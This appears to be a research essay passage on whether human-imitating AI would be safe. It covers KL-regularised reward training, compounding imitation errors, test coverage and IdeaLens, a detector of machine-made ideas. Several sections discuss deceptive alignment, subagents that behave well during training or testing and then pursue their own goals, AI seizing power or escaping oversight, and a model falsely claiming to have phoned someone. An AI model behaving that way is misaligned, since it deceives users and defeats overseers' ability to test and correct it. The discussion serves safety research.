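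*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) takes a similarly cautious approach with several existing models. The algorithm draws an output from one of k models at random. It is likely to accept the output only if even the models least likely to produce it give it a fair probability, and after R rejections it gives no answer. The algorithm's probability of producing any given output is at most R times the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it, where the user chooses s. So if at least s of the models are safe, an output that those safe models almost never produce stays rare. The method doesn't protect against a flaw that the models share.

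### Staying close to a learned imitator

Developers generally train today's assistants for reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from an ordinary base model, rather than using an imitator that asks for help. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues show how this training can still permit bad actions in new situations.

Their argument starts from an ideal imitator that considers every computable model of the human and gives more weight to simpler ones. One of these models matches the human until some event that has never happened before, and then does whatever earns the most reward. Until the event occurs, this model predicts the human exactly as well as an ordinary model does, so past data can't count against it. It gets less weight only because its program is longer, with extra instructions for recognising the event and maximising the reward.

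Because the imitator can't rule this model out, a reward-seeking agent can switch to the model's behaviour while adding little KL divergence from the imitator. If the extra instructions take 100 bits, the switch adds at most 100 bits in total, however long the agent acts. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

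A limit on TV would do worse, even if the base model were a perfect copy of the human. A TV limit of 0.01 would let the agent give a 1% probability to a reward-maximising act that the human would never commit. A finite limit on KL rules out acts that have zero probability under the base model, but it protects less against acts that have a small positive probability. With a KL limit of 10 nats (natural-log units), an event that the base model produces once in a billion runs could reach a probability of about 50%.

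Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent played a teacher, the base model played a student, and the agent earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student then gave empty replies. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the base model itself predicted more silence, so the agent could stay silent while using very little more of the budget.

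An agent with 10 nats did the same less consistently. That budget is enough for an agent to always do something the base model does in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues thought it implausible that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student in even one in 22,000 human conversations. The agent had stayed close to the base model but not to human behavior. GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts and preferred the base model's to the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time.

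The experiment shows that reward training can exploit a base model's tendency to continue a simple pattern. It doesn't confirm the more alarming part of the theory, that behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward is simple because it is nearly optimal. The resulting silence is hardly catastrophic, and the proof uses an ideal imitator that nobody can run. The argument also concerns agents that seek reward, and Cohen and colleagues expect such behaviour to be fairly unlikely when a developer simply samples from the imitator.

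Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to use the cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* as the base model. While the correct model of the human is among the leading candidates, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the human does. Any agent within a given KL divergence of the imitator is therefore also within that divergence of the human. The agent must be able to stop and ask for help, because the KL limit may rule out every action. Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to approximate this imitator. Where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to recommend substituting a group of ordinary models without a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities.

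### Errors over long tasks

Small differences can also grow during a task, because a system's early choices affect which situations it encounters later. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed a system that learns to imitate an expert using examples only from situations the expert encountered. After one mistake, the system may reach a situation for which it has no examples, and may then keep making mistakes until the task ends.

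If the imitator errs with probability ε at each step in situations the expert would encounter, the expected number of errors over T steps can reach about T²ε. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can spoil. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and a task of 100 steps, an imitator that always recovers at once averages 0.01 errors per run, while one that never recovers averages about 0.5. A test that gives each imitator situations from human-run tasks and compares its next action with a human's would measure the same ε for both.

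Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to hand over control gradually, so that the imitator also trains in situations its own choices create. This improved performance in two video games, and it reduces the growth from T² to T when mistakes are roughly recoverable.

Later work shows that quadratic growth isn't inevitable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied imitators trained to maximize the log-probability of the expert's actions, as language models are when they learn to predict text. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the imitator uses one set of parameters throughout, errors grow at most linearly. For experts who act partly at random, as people do, quadratic growth can be unavoidable without further conditions. In the paper's tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator fell no further behind the expert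 as the task got longer. The results for text generation were similar but less clear-cut.

These theorems assume that the set of policies the imitator can learn includes the expert's. They also bound the average loss, and the bound shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. If a run counts as a loss of 1 when it contains a given disaster and 0 otherwise, the theorems bound the difference between the imitator's and the expert's probability of that disaster. This bound has the same weakness for rare events as a bound on TV.

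Language models seem prone to errors that lead to more errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models the plan and knowledge a task required, so they only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy still fell on longer tasks, partly because models were more likely to make a mistake when their earlier output contained mistakes. *LEAD* (2026) reports that larger models make fewer errors per step but that scale alone doesn't stop errors from compounding. These results are a reason to test whole tasks. They don't show that a long task makes a model less human, because both papers measure correctness rather than resemblance to people, who also make more mistakes in long tasks.

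Testing whole tasks isn't enough by itself to establish the risk of a long deployment. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of agents that act over many steps, concludes that a record without failures puts an upper limit on the risk of a whole campaign only when combined with a model of how much harm failures cause.

### Situations missing from the test

A limit on TV found in one mix of situations may not hold in another. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. Suppose 1 in 100,000 test miles has snow. A car that drives exactly like a human on clear roads and nothing like one in snow then has a TV from the human of at most 1 in 100,000 per test mile. For a customer who drives in snow on nearly every trip, the same car's TV could be close to 1.

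More tests from the same mix help very slowly. Srivastava considers models that behave identically except in one kind of situation, which makes up a share ε of the tests and δ of real use. For any method of estimating the risk in real use from m test outputs, some such model makes the expected error at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m,

where L is how much more harm the model does in that situation, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the situation makes up 1 in 100,000 tests and all of real use, and L is 1, then 10,000 tests leave an expected error of at least 0.23 in the worst case. The tester can't tell a harmless model from one that does harm on every trip, because about 90% of such test runs never include the situation.

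A tester who suspects that snow causes failures can drive in snow. Choosing the tests helps much less when nobody knows which condition matters. Srivastava proves that if the condition is hidden at random among all possible inputs, each new query has only a probability of ε of hitting it, however cleverly the tester uses the earlier answers. A language model might also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. In that case, running more tests that it can detect won't show how it behaves in ordinary use.

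## Arguments over whether an indistinguishable imitator would be safe

Tests cover only some situations, so anyone who trusts an imitator in other situations needs an argument that it will keep acting like a person. Researchers have argued for years about whether it will, mostly in blog posts and forum threads.

### The copycat that learns to fail

In *Against mimicry*, an essay from his AI control blog on the website Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do and does it. The argument for its safety is that it never does anything its user wouldn't do. The user wouldn't scheme to take over the world, for example, so the copycat won't either. Christiano thought this ruled out most catastrophes in an exceptionally simple way.

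He also offered answers to three common objections. To the objection that a person can't be "in the AI's situation", he answered that a user can operate the AI by remote control. The AI then has examples of commands in its own format, which it can learn to predict from its sensor readings. For tasks that people are bad at, he suggested that the AI could imitate a person who already has help from a simpler AI, such as one that handles a robot's basic motions. To the objection that predicting a person is a roundabout way to solve a problem, he answered that a predictor can use any technique that helps, including a planning algorithm to predict which plan the person will choose.

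The flaw he considered serious is that a machine usually can't match a person exactly, even if it is better than people at many things. In his example, a human stacks some blocks in about three seconds in 95% of trials and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks but can knock them over just as the human does. The table compares two behaviors the robot might learn.

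| | Robot that always fails | Robot that stacks slowly in 95% of trials and fails in 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that robot and human do the same thing | 5% | 0.25% |
| KL divergence from the human | about 3 nats | infinite |
| TV from the human | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Towers built | none | 95 in 100 |

The KL divergence in the last column is infinite because the human never takes ten seconds. By the first two measures, the robot that never builds a tower is the better imitation. The total variation distance is the same for both robots. The user wants the slow tower, which the human never produces and a detector would catch at once.

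Christiano concluded that the copycat is not guaranteed to do only what its user would do. When it can't match the user, its behaviour depends on how training scores imperfect imitations. He thought it sensible to fall back on maximising an objective, such as a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour, though he still hoped to fix direct imitation. The theorem on online imitation avoids the problem by assuming that the imitator can take the same actions as the human.

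Language models also have this flaw, because they can type any sentence a person can but can't always make it true. If a treasurer asks whether anyone has checked a duplicate invoice, a colleague might write, "Yes, I rang them this morning." A model without a telephone would imitate the colleague most closely by writing the same sentence, which would be a lie. The treasurer needs to be told that the model can't make calls, an answer no colleague would give.

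### Extinction as a bad imitation

Cohen and Hutter consider a far more capable imitator. They argue that it probably won't cause human extinction, because that would be such a poor imitation of any human. They also argue that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who predicts a disaster to make every step of the story plausible, because training pushes the system towards a target that is safe in this respect.

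The obvious objection is that training shapes an imitator's behavior only in the situations its data covers. An imitator that seized power would certainly be distinguishable from a person, but the seizure might be the first evidence of the difference. Cohen and Hutter therefore have to show that an imitator that does well on its training data will probably also do well in situations outside it. They argue for this by answering six arguments to the contrary, in most of which a subroutine takes over the imitator for its own ends.

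#### An internal planner

One of the six comes from David Krueger (2019), who set it out in a LessWrong post called *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*

1. Human decisions come from planning. A flexible program trained to copy those decisions, with a preference for simple explanations, should learn something close to the planning process behind them.
2. The program won't learn exactly the right process.
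3. It might therefore contain a planner with the wrong aims. Such a planner would probably seek things that are useful for almost any aim, such as resources and influence, and so could be dangerous.

A human might plan only a certain distance into the future, while a program imitating that human might learn to plan with no time limit. Krueger was unsure how much this difference mattered. He noted that small errors in imitation might be harmless and that developers might restrict the program so that it could not learn to plan.

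Cohen and Hutter answer a stronger version of the argument, in which the imitator finds that some human actions are most simply described as the best possible way to achieve X. It then pursues X in the best possible way, which includes taking control of humanity to make sure X is achieved. They reply that no human has ever acted like that, and that even very thorough human work, such as agonising for hours over the wording of a paper, is easy to distinguish from such behaviour. An imitator also has to account for all of its data, and the theory that people act like people in most contexts but like perfect optimisers in a few is more complicated than the theory that they always act like people.

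This is a good answer to the stronger version. A planner without limits would make unhuman choices in many ordinary situations, because control over people and resources helps with nearly everything, and the data would count against it each time. The answer is weaker against Krueger's own example. A treasurer who plans one year ahead and one who plans ten years ahead will handle a duplicate invoice the same way, so no number of such invoices would show how far ahead the treasurer plans. Cohen and Hutter say that if a small change would lead to a better explanation of the data, an advanced algorithm will probably make it. But the data can favor one explanation only if they include decisions on which the two disagree. Otherwise the algorithm's preference for simplicity determines which one it chooses, and a planner without a time limit may well be the simpler program.

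A commenter under Krueger's post argued that the human accepts correction, so an imitator that did not would act differently, and a detector could tell. For example, if the human could take over an AI lab by force but has never tried, even a fairly simple detector should recognise that an imitator that does try is not behaving like this person. Subtler plans would be harder to recognise, so the commenter wanted the detector to have access to the imitator's internal states, and suggested that noticing a harmful plan there should be no harder than inventing it. Krueger replied that he didn't expect anyone to have such an idealised detector in time, and that he was concerned with the systems people would actually build in the coming decades.

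Text detectors differ greatly from the one the commenter described. Pangram analyzes finished documents, most of which have nothing to do with taking over a lab, and it has no access to the computation that produced them.

#### Good behaviour as a strategy

Another of the six is the argument from deceptive alignment, which Cohen and Hutter adapt from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues.

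1. Training might produce a network that works out what a person would do and outputs that.
2. It might instead produce a network that contains a subagent, a part with its own goal and an understanding that the network is in training.
3. The subagent would let the network imitate people accurately during training, because errors would cause the training process to alter it.
4. The two networks fit the data equally well, so the second might emerge, and after deployment it could act on its own goal.

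Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that this might happen. Cohen and Hutter point out that the paper's examples involve agents trained by reinforcement learning, so applying them to imitators needs a separate argument. They think that argument fails in two places.

First, the subagent would have to believe that the world continues after the next adjustment to the network, and care what the adjusted network does. Cohen and Hutter see nothing in imitation training that favours such beliefs, because the subagent is useful only for its effect on the current prediction. This is less reassuring for language models, because their training text includes many accounts of how developers train and deploy them, and predicting articles about AI may require that information. But that doesn't necessarily mean any part of the model uses the information to choose its own outputs, so Cohen and Hutter's argument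 still has some force.

Cohen and Hutter's second reply is that training would gradually remove the subagent. During training, its only job is to approve the output of the part of the network that imitates people. A fixed "yes" would work just as well, and the network could use the freed capacity to imitate people better. The subagent can't prevent this, because its only real choice is whether to approve. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive and that it depends on the network's design. It also overlooks that training adjusts a parameter only if a small change in it would affect the output. If the subagent approves so firmly that small changes make no difference, training may leave it almost unchanged.

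Experiments with hidden triggers show that a network can behave well until a particular cue appears, but researchers put those triggers there on purpose. Whether imitation training would produce such a network without anyone intending it is still an open question, though Cohen and Hutter have the stronger argument on it. Their conclusion is narrower than it may seem, however, because developers now train assistants partly for competence, and Cohen and Hutter regard agents trained to be as competent as possible over the long term as a serious extinction risk.

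### Replacing people one at a time

*Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, a LessWrong post, goes further than Cohen and Hutter and claims a proof. It assumes that for any human H there is a machine m(H) that passes a strong form of the Turing test, meaning that no detector can statistically tell the two apart by their outputs. The detector may combine people and machines and use up to 10^30 computing operations in total. It compares many copies of H with many copies of m(H) over about a year of life, starting from ordinary states such as being sleepy, surprised or slightly tipsy. The post defends the assumption by arguing that the brain is a kind of computer, so another machine can carry out the same function.

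The post calls an AI system aligned if it leads to the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, as continued human government would.

1. Make a copy of every person on Earth that passes the strong test.
2. Replace one person with their copy, starting at the top with someone like the US president.
3. If the replacement changed the outcome for the world detectably, the rest of the world would be a detector that could tell the copy from the person. The copy would then have failed the test, contrary to the assumption.
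4. Replace everyone else in the same way. Since no single step changes the outcome, a world run by copies turns out just as a world run by people would.

Nobody would have to be removed from office, since the copies could receive information from the world and have robots carry out their decisions. A second version of the proof replaces the members of the best possible team of up to ten billion people for any given goal.

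Small differences can add up over so many steps. If each replacement changes the probability of some outcome by at most d, then N replacements change it by at most N × d. With eight billion people and a d of one in a million, this gives no useful limit. To keep the total change below 1%, d has to be about one in a trillion, which is much stricter than requiring a copy to pass for its original. The computing limit is also a problem. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, eight billion people use up 10^30 operations in about a day and a half, so the rest of the world is too large to count as a permitted detector. The post's author concedes that a world-sized detector is overkill and expects a smaller one around each copy to work roughly as well, though the proof would be less tidy.

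One commenter, apparently a user called jimrandomh, objected that an AI smarter than people would realise it was being tested and act as the testers wanted, then follow its real goal once it saw signs that the test was over. The author answered that such a system would have failed the test, because its later behaviour distinguished it from a human. To pass, it has to act as the human would in all circumstances, including when nobody is looking.

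The critic replied that a test is "something you do before it matters". Suppose a bank tests applicants for trustworthiness, and a teller who passed steals everything within reach and flees. Anyone who says the theft means the teller failed the test misunderstands what tests are for. The critic then imagined that the bank had advertised the job both at a community college and on a private forum for con artists who are masterful actors. The test would be almost worthless, because the con artists would pretend to be college applicants until it was too late. The bank should try not to attract them at all. For AI, the equivalent is to avoid training methods that could produce a superintelligence without anyone knowing.

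The author described the strong test as "a purely mathematical criterion" that no one actually carries out, and compared it to a building's centre of mass, which exists whether or not anyone has measured it. A critic asked what use the criterion was, since it seemed to mean only that aligned AI is aligned. The author disagreed, because a human might also kill you if given the chance, and a copy only has to be as likely to do so. The author considered the criterion useful because we know from history what happens when millions of humans live together.

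One commenter objected that a perfect copy of human government would inherit the failures of human institutions, including dictatorship, corruption and genocide. The author accepted this but said that matching the outcome without AI would still be a considerable success. Another commenter suggested restating the post as a conditional claim that if someone can build a machine that makes human imitators, the technical part of alignment is mostly solved, leaving human politics and the danger that someone else builds an unsafe superintelligence. The author thought making the imitators was by far the easiest of these three problems, while a critic considered all of them hard. A later commenter put the chance of an AI passing the strong test below 1%.

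### Two meanings of "indistinguishable"

The two sides used "indistinguishable" differently. The post's author meant that the system acts as the human would, with the same probabilities, in every situation it will face. The critics meant that certain detectors had found no difference in a certain sample of behaviour. A system that is indistinguishable in the first sense will pass any fair test, apart from errors due to chance, but a system that passes a test may still differ from the human in situations the test left out.

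Most of the disagreement goes away once being indistinguishable is separated from passing a test for it. Apart from the problems with small differences and computing limits, the author is right that copies with this property would leave the world as people would have left it, but the critics are right that nobody can observe the property and that passing a test doesn't establish it. The author's definition encouraged the confusion. It describes a year of life from run-of-the-mill starting conditions, which sounds like an experiment, and such a year might not include a war or a chance to stage a coup. "A year" becomes "all circumstances" only in the comments.

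The remaining dispute is whether a passed test, together with what developers know about the training, makes the property likely. The post's author thought it does, because developers can look for the smallest model that mimics a person, and a small model lacks the capacity for exotic behaviour. Cohen and Hutter rely on a similar preference for simplicity. Krueger does too, but fears that the simplest program that fits the data will be a planner. Simplicity can't settle the dispute until someone shows which kind of program counts as simple under real training methods.

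Pangram can tell current models' documents from people's, so those models don't have the property in the post's strong form, and the proof doesn't apply to them. A defender of the style argument could weaken the property to cover only decisions. The new proof would also have to assume that the world responds to a president's decisions and not to how she phrases them.

### The actress who predicts drunks

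The bank teller and the con artists are people with goals of their own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of current AI development, has a comparison that is meant to show why a language model might resemble them. An online supplement to the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares, *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, asks the reader to picture an excellent actress who learns to predict the behaviour of all the drunks in a bar. The point is that predicting many people takes different machinery from being one of them. The argument can be put this way:

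1. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting what many different people write.
2. Something can predict people very well without being like them, as the actress can predict drunks while sober.
3. So a model's human-sounding text does not show that it has human goals, or that it will act like a human when it matters.

In one version, the performer is an alien who learns her lines in a human play perfectly but still has purposes that the play does not reveal.

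Zack Davis (2024) replied with a dialogue, *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*. Its pessimist, Doomimir, holds a view close to Yudkowsky's, and its optimist, Simplicia, doubts that comparing an AI to an actress playing a drunk character proves much. Doomimir says that being drunk would only hinder the actress, and that predicting nice people likewise doesn't make a system nice. Simplicia answers that safety doesn't depend on whether the actress is really drunk, "as long as she stays in character". On her view, an AI doesn't need to feel kind if it reliably does what a kind person would do.

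Doomimir doubts that it would do so reliably, because a system trained to look right on some inputs could behave very strangely on others. Simplicia cites an experiment as evidence that training can find the intended rule. Researchers trained a small network on some of the sums in clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 gives 2 on a twelve-hour clock. The network learned to place the numbers on a circle and do the equivalent of counting round it, so it also gave correct answers to sums left out of its training. Doomimir replies that goodness, unlike arithmetic, doesn't have one correct solution.

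Simplicia and Doomimir also discuss a video-game agent trained on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand edge. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still ran to the right. Simplicia says that moving the coin in only a couple of percent of the training levels fixes this. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted the failure, since a fix found after the first mistake doesn't help if that mistake is fatal.

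Simplicia then asks for a prediction, since an actress behind the character should make some difference to what the system does. Doomimir answers that it may not be possible to test this safely, because a con man who repays a $5 loan may only be hoping to borrow more. This repeats the critics' answer about the bank teller. Simplicia's phrase about staying in character refers to behavior in all situations, which repaying $5 doesn't establish.

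The comparison with an actress supports the conclusion that human-sounding text is weak evidence of human goals, but it does much less to show that a model has other goals. An actress has a life outside the theatre before anyone hires her, whereas a network starts with random parameters and training shapes all of it. Simplicia makes this objection when she says that a language model is not an agent that has a model of people: "The model is the model." Doomimir's best answer is that human raters in later training reward what looks good to them and sometimes make mistakes, so training favours a system that works out what raters will approve over one that is simply nice. That argument concerns reward training and does not change Cohen and Hutter's conclusion about a pure imitator.

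### Whether a safe system has to be human-like

All of these writers treat likeness to humans as what would make an AI safe, or at least treat its absence as worrying. Joe Carlsmith (2025) questions this in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book that he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic. He reads the book's main argument roughly as follows.

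1. Current methods produce AI systems with a tangle of strange drives that happen to lead to well-rewarded behaviour in training.
2. The world that such a system would most like to bring about is worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligent system of this kind could take over the world and create it.
4. So if anyone builds one, it will.

Carlsmith has some doubts about the first premise, because models learn human concepts such as honesty very early and often behave well on inputs unlike those in training. But he finds it plausible and asks what would follow. He argues that a system with strange motives will behave oddly on some inputs. This would lead to disaster only if the odd behaviour occurred on inputs the system actually meets when it could do great harm, and if it took the form of seizing power. He thinks the book does too little to show that these conditions would be met.

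Carlsmith's main comparison is with image classifiers. They can mistake a slightly altered photograph for something quite different when no person would be fooled, so they evidently don't recognise cats as people do. But they still label most new photographs of cats correctly. He thinks refusing to seize power may be a similar task. The system has to recognise and reject forbidden options, and its concept of "forbidden" may differ from the human one in cases that never come up.

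He illustrates this with two AI systems. One values honesty and the other values "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. If the first system is safe because it refuses to lie its way to power, the second may be safe too, as long as the two concepts agree in the cases that arise. People's concepts of honesty also differ a little, but if Bob and Sally would disagree about some bizarre hypothetical lies, that gives us little reason to expect Bob to deceive his employer.

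Carlsmith accepts that slightly wrong values become dangerous if a system pursues them without limit over the long term. Recognising a cat requires a less exact concept than producing the most cat-like image possible, because the search for an extreme will find any error in the concept. He therefore wants developers to build systems that follow instructions and reject certain actions, instead of systems they would trust to run the world. A system with a long-term task may still find a harmful route that its prohibitions don't cover, or may behave well in training only so that it can gain power later. Strange motives also make a system's behaviour harder to predict. Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in machines smarter than people, but he is more hopeful about systems of intermediate ability.

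The comparison with classifiers doesn't establish how reliable a system must be to be safe. Suppose a system rejects 99.9% of its opportunities to escape oversight, which would be an excellent score for labelling photographs. If it has 1,000 independent opportunities, the chance that it takes at least one is about 63%. Carlsmith says that the standard must be radically higher when the whole world is at stake. He also expects that if a few copies of a moderately capable system misbehaved, people could use the many others to help contain them. That is reasonable only if the copies don't all fail in the same situation, which they might because they share the same parameters.

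His argument limits the refutation argument. Even if a successful detector removes the general guarantee of safety, it doesn't show that the system is dangerous. A developer may have other grounds for trusting it, just as an engineer can trust a classifier that recognizes cats differently from the way humans do. Those grounds must be evidence about the decisions in question. For the charity's payment system, the evidence would be records of how it handles invoices, including unusual ones and ones it could profit from mishandling.

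## Experiments that separate wording from ideas

The style argument assumes that only wording distinguishes machine text from human text. Researchers can test this by removing a document's wording and checking whether a detector still works on what remains. Rajendhran and colleagues did this in October 2026 with IdeaLens, their detector that works from outlines. It detected 91.1% of machine text with a false-positive rate of 0.6%, which shows that wording is not the only difference. It is harder to establish what the remaining difference is and whether it matters to people who rely on the model.

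### How IdeaLens works

Nobody has a large collection of documents labeled by who thought of the ideas, so Rajendhran and colleagues used labels for who wrote the words but hid the words from the detector.

1. They took about a million English web pages of at least 500 words, including news articles, product reviews and personal blogs. An earlier version of Pangram had labelled each page as either entirely human or entirely machine-written. They assumed that whoever wrote the words had usually supplied the ideas too.
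2. Versions of Google's Gemini model reduced each page to an outline, an ordered list of points. Each point had a role, such as "evidence" or "recommendation", and a short description of its content.
3. Gemini then rewrote each outline in neutral language without seeing the original page. On average, less than 1% of the five-word sequences in a rewritten outline also appeared in the page.
4. A language model learned to predict Pangram's label from the rewritten outline. This became IdeaLens.
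5. As a control, a second copy of the same model learned from the same pages and labels, but with the full text as its input. This became ProseLens.

Stanley Druckenmiller's op-ed, for example, is reduced to 17 points. One is a problem (holding down bond yields lets politicians put off spending cuts) and another is a recommendation (limit the government's bond purchases to routine ones). IdeaLens put the probability that the ideas came from AI at 98.3%, above its threshold of 86.3%. This result counts only weakly against Paul Gigot's defence of the piece, because it is a statistical prediction, not evidence of how Druckenmiller worked.

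ProseLens flagged 98.9% of machine documents and 0.7% of human ones. The full text is therefore more informative than the outline, but most of the signal remains when the original wording is removed.

Some of the original wording might have leaked into the outlines, so Rajendhran and colleagues also ran Pangram 4 on them. It classified almost all of the rewritten text as machine-written or machine-assisted, whoever wrote the original page. Its scores still separated outlines of human pages from outlines of machine pages somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.733, but IdeaLens reached 0.995 on the same outlines. Leftover wording that Pangram can detect is therefore unlikely to explain IdeaLens's result.

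A cruder test supports the same conclusion. One benchmark inserts invisible characters into machine text to confuse detectors. ProseLens flagged none of these 1,500 documents, while IdeaLens, whose outlines omit these characters, flagged 86.4%.

### Models that write from a person's plan

The borrowed labels also mean that IdeaLens might have learned to recognise subjects, if machine-written web pages favour certain ones. To check what it responds to, Rajendhran and colleagues took 237 human web pages and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models write six new versions of each, from increasingly detailed instructions.

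| What the model received | Human points with a match in the new version | IdeaLens flags | Pangram 4 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document type and subject | 30% | 94.9% | 100% |
| Also genre, audience and tone | 45% | 91.1% | 100% |
| Also the central theme | 83% | 86.1% | 100% |
| Also the order of the points' roles | 84% | 78.9% | 99.6% |
| The theme and the full outline | 98% | 23.6% | 98.3% |
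| The full outline, with an order to add nothing | 99% | 6.8% | 92.4% |

IdeaLens must respond to more than the subject, because it flagged only 3.4% of the originals and each new version has the same subject as its original. Long instructions alone do not lower its score, since it flagged more than 96% of the new versions at every level of detail when the plans came from machine-written pages.

Detection falls most when the instructions begin to include the content of the person's points. A model given only the central theme produced points similar to 83% of the person's, by a loose measure, yet IdeaLens still flagged most of the results. It seems to respond more to the details of a point than to its gist.

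This partly supports the style argument. When a model writes up a person's plan, its ideas usually pass as human and only its wording is detectable. Across 12 benchmarks in which models polished, translated, rewrote or wrote up people's ideas, IdeaLens flagged an average of 5.3% of the documents and Pangram flagged 56.2%. The premise that only the wording differs fails when the model has to decide for itself what to say. Safety arguments are mostly about that case, because they concern what a system does when nobody has planned its actions.

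### People who write from a machine's plan

Rajendhran and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 50 short stories, and 17 computer science students and academics each received outlines of some of them. Without seeing the originals, they wrote new stories that followed the outlines as closely as possible. They worked in person, which made it harder to use AI secretly.

IdeaLens flagged 34 of the 50 human-written stories (68%), Pangram 4 flagged four, and ProseLens flagged none. Those flags were correct because a model had supplied the ideas. In another benchmark, where people planned the stories themselves, IdeaLens flagged about 0.1% of 1,345.

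The sample was only fifty stories, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 54% to 79%. One model supplied all the plans, which included names that the model often uses, such as Mara for characters and Bellweather for towns. When the researchers replaced the names with random ones, the average probability of AI ideas fell from 79.8% to 69.4%, so names account for some of the signal but not most of it. The stories that IdeaLens missed generally followed their outlines but added events or details of an imaginary world. When IdeaLens received the full stories instead of outlines, it flagged only three, perhaps because the full text contained more of the writers' own details.

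IdeaLens also works in languages it was not trained on, because Gemini writes the outline in English whatever the document's language. In Amharic, Pangram flagged none of the machine-written pages and IdeaLens flagged 96.0%. Across 24 languages, IdeaLens flagged 95.3% of the pages a model wrote when given only a subject and 0.7% of the pages a model wrote from a person's outline.

All these results depend on a language model to extract the ideas, and that model might add machine-like features. But it would add them to human documents as well, and IdeaLens flags very few of those. Using a different company's model to write the outlines left 98.8% of the verdicts unchanged. Verdicts on documents close to the threshold are much less stable, because the extractor produces a slightly different outline each time. Only 52.5% of these documents received the same verdict from five successive outlines.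 This instability matters a great deal to the document's author but has much less effect on a comparison of thousands of documents.

### Whether people and models had the same information

Many of these comparisons are not fair tests of imitation because the people and models were not in the same situation. For example, one of the human web pages was a restaurant review by someone who had eaten there, while the model had only a single line of instructions. A person reviewing a restaurant they had never visited might be vague too, but none of the experiments asked people to write from the same bare instructions.

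Two of the benchmarks come closer to a fair comparison. In one, models wrote essays from the same assignments as students, and IdeaLens flagged 99.4% of the models' essays and 0.1% of the students'. In the other, models wrote peer reviews after receiving the scientific paper, as human reviewers do, and IdeaLens flagged 64.8% of one set of model reviews, 70.9% of another, and almost none of the human reviews. These gaps mean the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine outlines is at least about 0.99 for the essays and 0.65 for the reviews.

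A lack of information therefore can't explain the whole difference. Reviewers have years of experience, but models have been trained on an enormous amount of scientific writing, and a model that closely imitated reviewers would have to use that training as reviewers use their experience.

### What marks an idea as machine-made

IdeaLens separates human from machine outlines almost as well when the points are shuffled, but does little better than chance when given only their roles. To find out which kinds of content affect its scores, Rajendhran and colleagues had language models compare the points it scored as most human with those it scored as most machine-like, which produced 79 features. On 13,616 further points, 64 of the features clearly went in the expected direction and one went in the opposite direction.

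Details in human writing tend to bear on the writer's conclusion. For example, a camera reviewer notes that the battery hatch won't open while the camera is on a tripod. A machine-written review of a speaker praises its sound, low power use and simple controls, but the same praise would fit almost any speaker. Machine text can also look specific without being usable, such as advice that software teams handle technical obstacles with "risk reduction strategies" that doesn't explain how.

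Machine-written articles make claims that go beyond the evidence more often than human-written ones do. One machine article predicts that a newly released Kia will "establish a permanent legacy", while a human article about a new fleet of vehicles gives only the expected date of the first service.

Machine text also tends to leave out drawbacks and obstacles. One machine-written review calls the MacBook Air an ideal balance of power, battery life, build and software, and mentions no drawback. In a human-written text, by contrast, a dog owner plans to attempt only the first level of a training certificate because the nearest facility is 250 miles away.

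The table lists some individual features. The score is the chance that IdeaLens rates a point with the feature as more human than a point without it, so 0.5 means the feature makes no difference.

| Feature | Share of points that have it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Promises every benefit at once | 2.4% | 0.27 |
| Could be about anything | 21.9% | 0.35 |
| Promises guaranteed and lasting success | 2.4% | 0.38 |
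| Contains details that serve no purpose | 3.9% | 0.66 |
| Gives a source that a reader could find | 14.6% | 0.67 |
| Claims credit only for one's own part | 6.7% | 0.68 |

Each of these is a weak clue, and IdeaLens does well because it combines many points from each document. The scores describe IdeaLens's verdicts, not who wrote the documents. Language models proposed the features and rated the points. When a second model repeated the ratings, it agreed with the first on the direction of nearly all the features but only moderately on which points had them.

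### Habits of style or faults in advice

A defender of the style argument can reply that this is still style, at a larger scale than the sentence. People write brochures and press releases that promise every benefit and omit the drawbacks, and readers know to discount them. The human ideas are also not better in every way, since details that serve no purpose are one of the marks of a human author. And the machine-like features mostly disappear when a model works from a person's plan, which suggests that the model adds them to fill gaps in its instructions.

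On the other side, advice with these features can lead people to make bad decisions. Suppose the treasurer asks for a memo on the duplicate invoice. A colleague's memo recommends holding the payment and warns that the supplier stops deliveries when a bill is ten days late. A chatbot's memo also recommends holding it, and adds that this will protect the charity's funds and strengthen its relationship with the supplier. Both memos are clear, but only the colleague's lets the treasurer see that she needs to ring the supplier this week.

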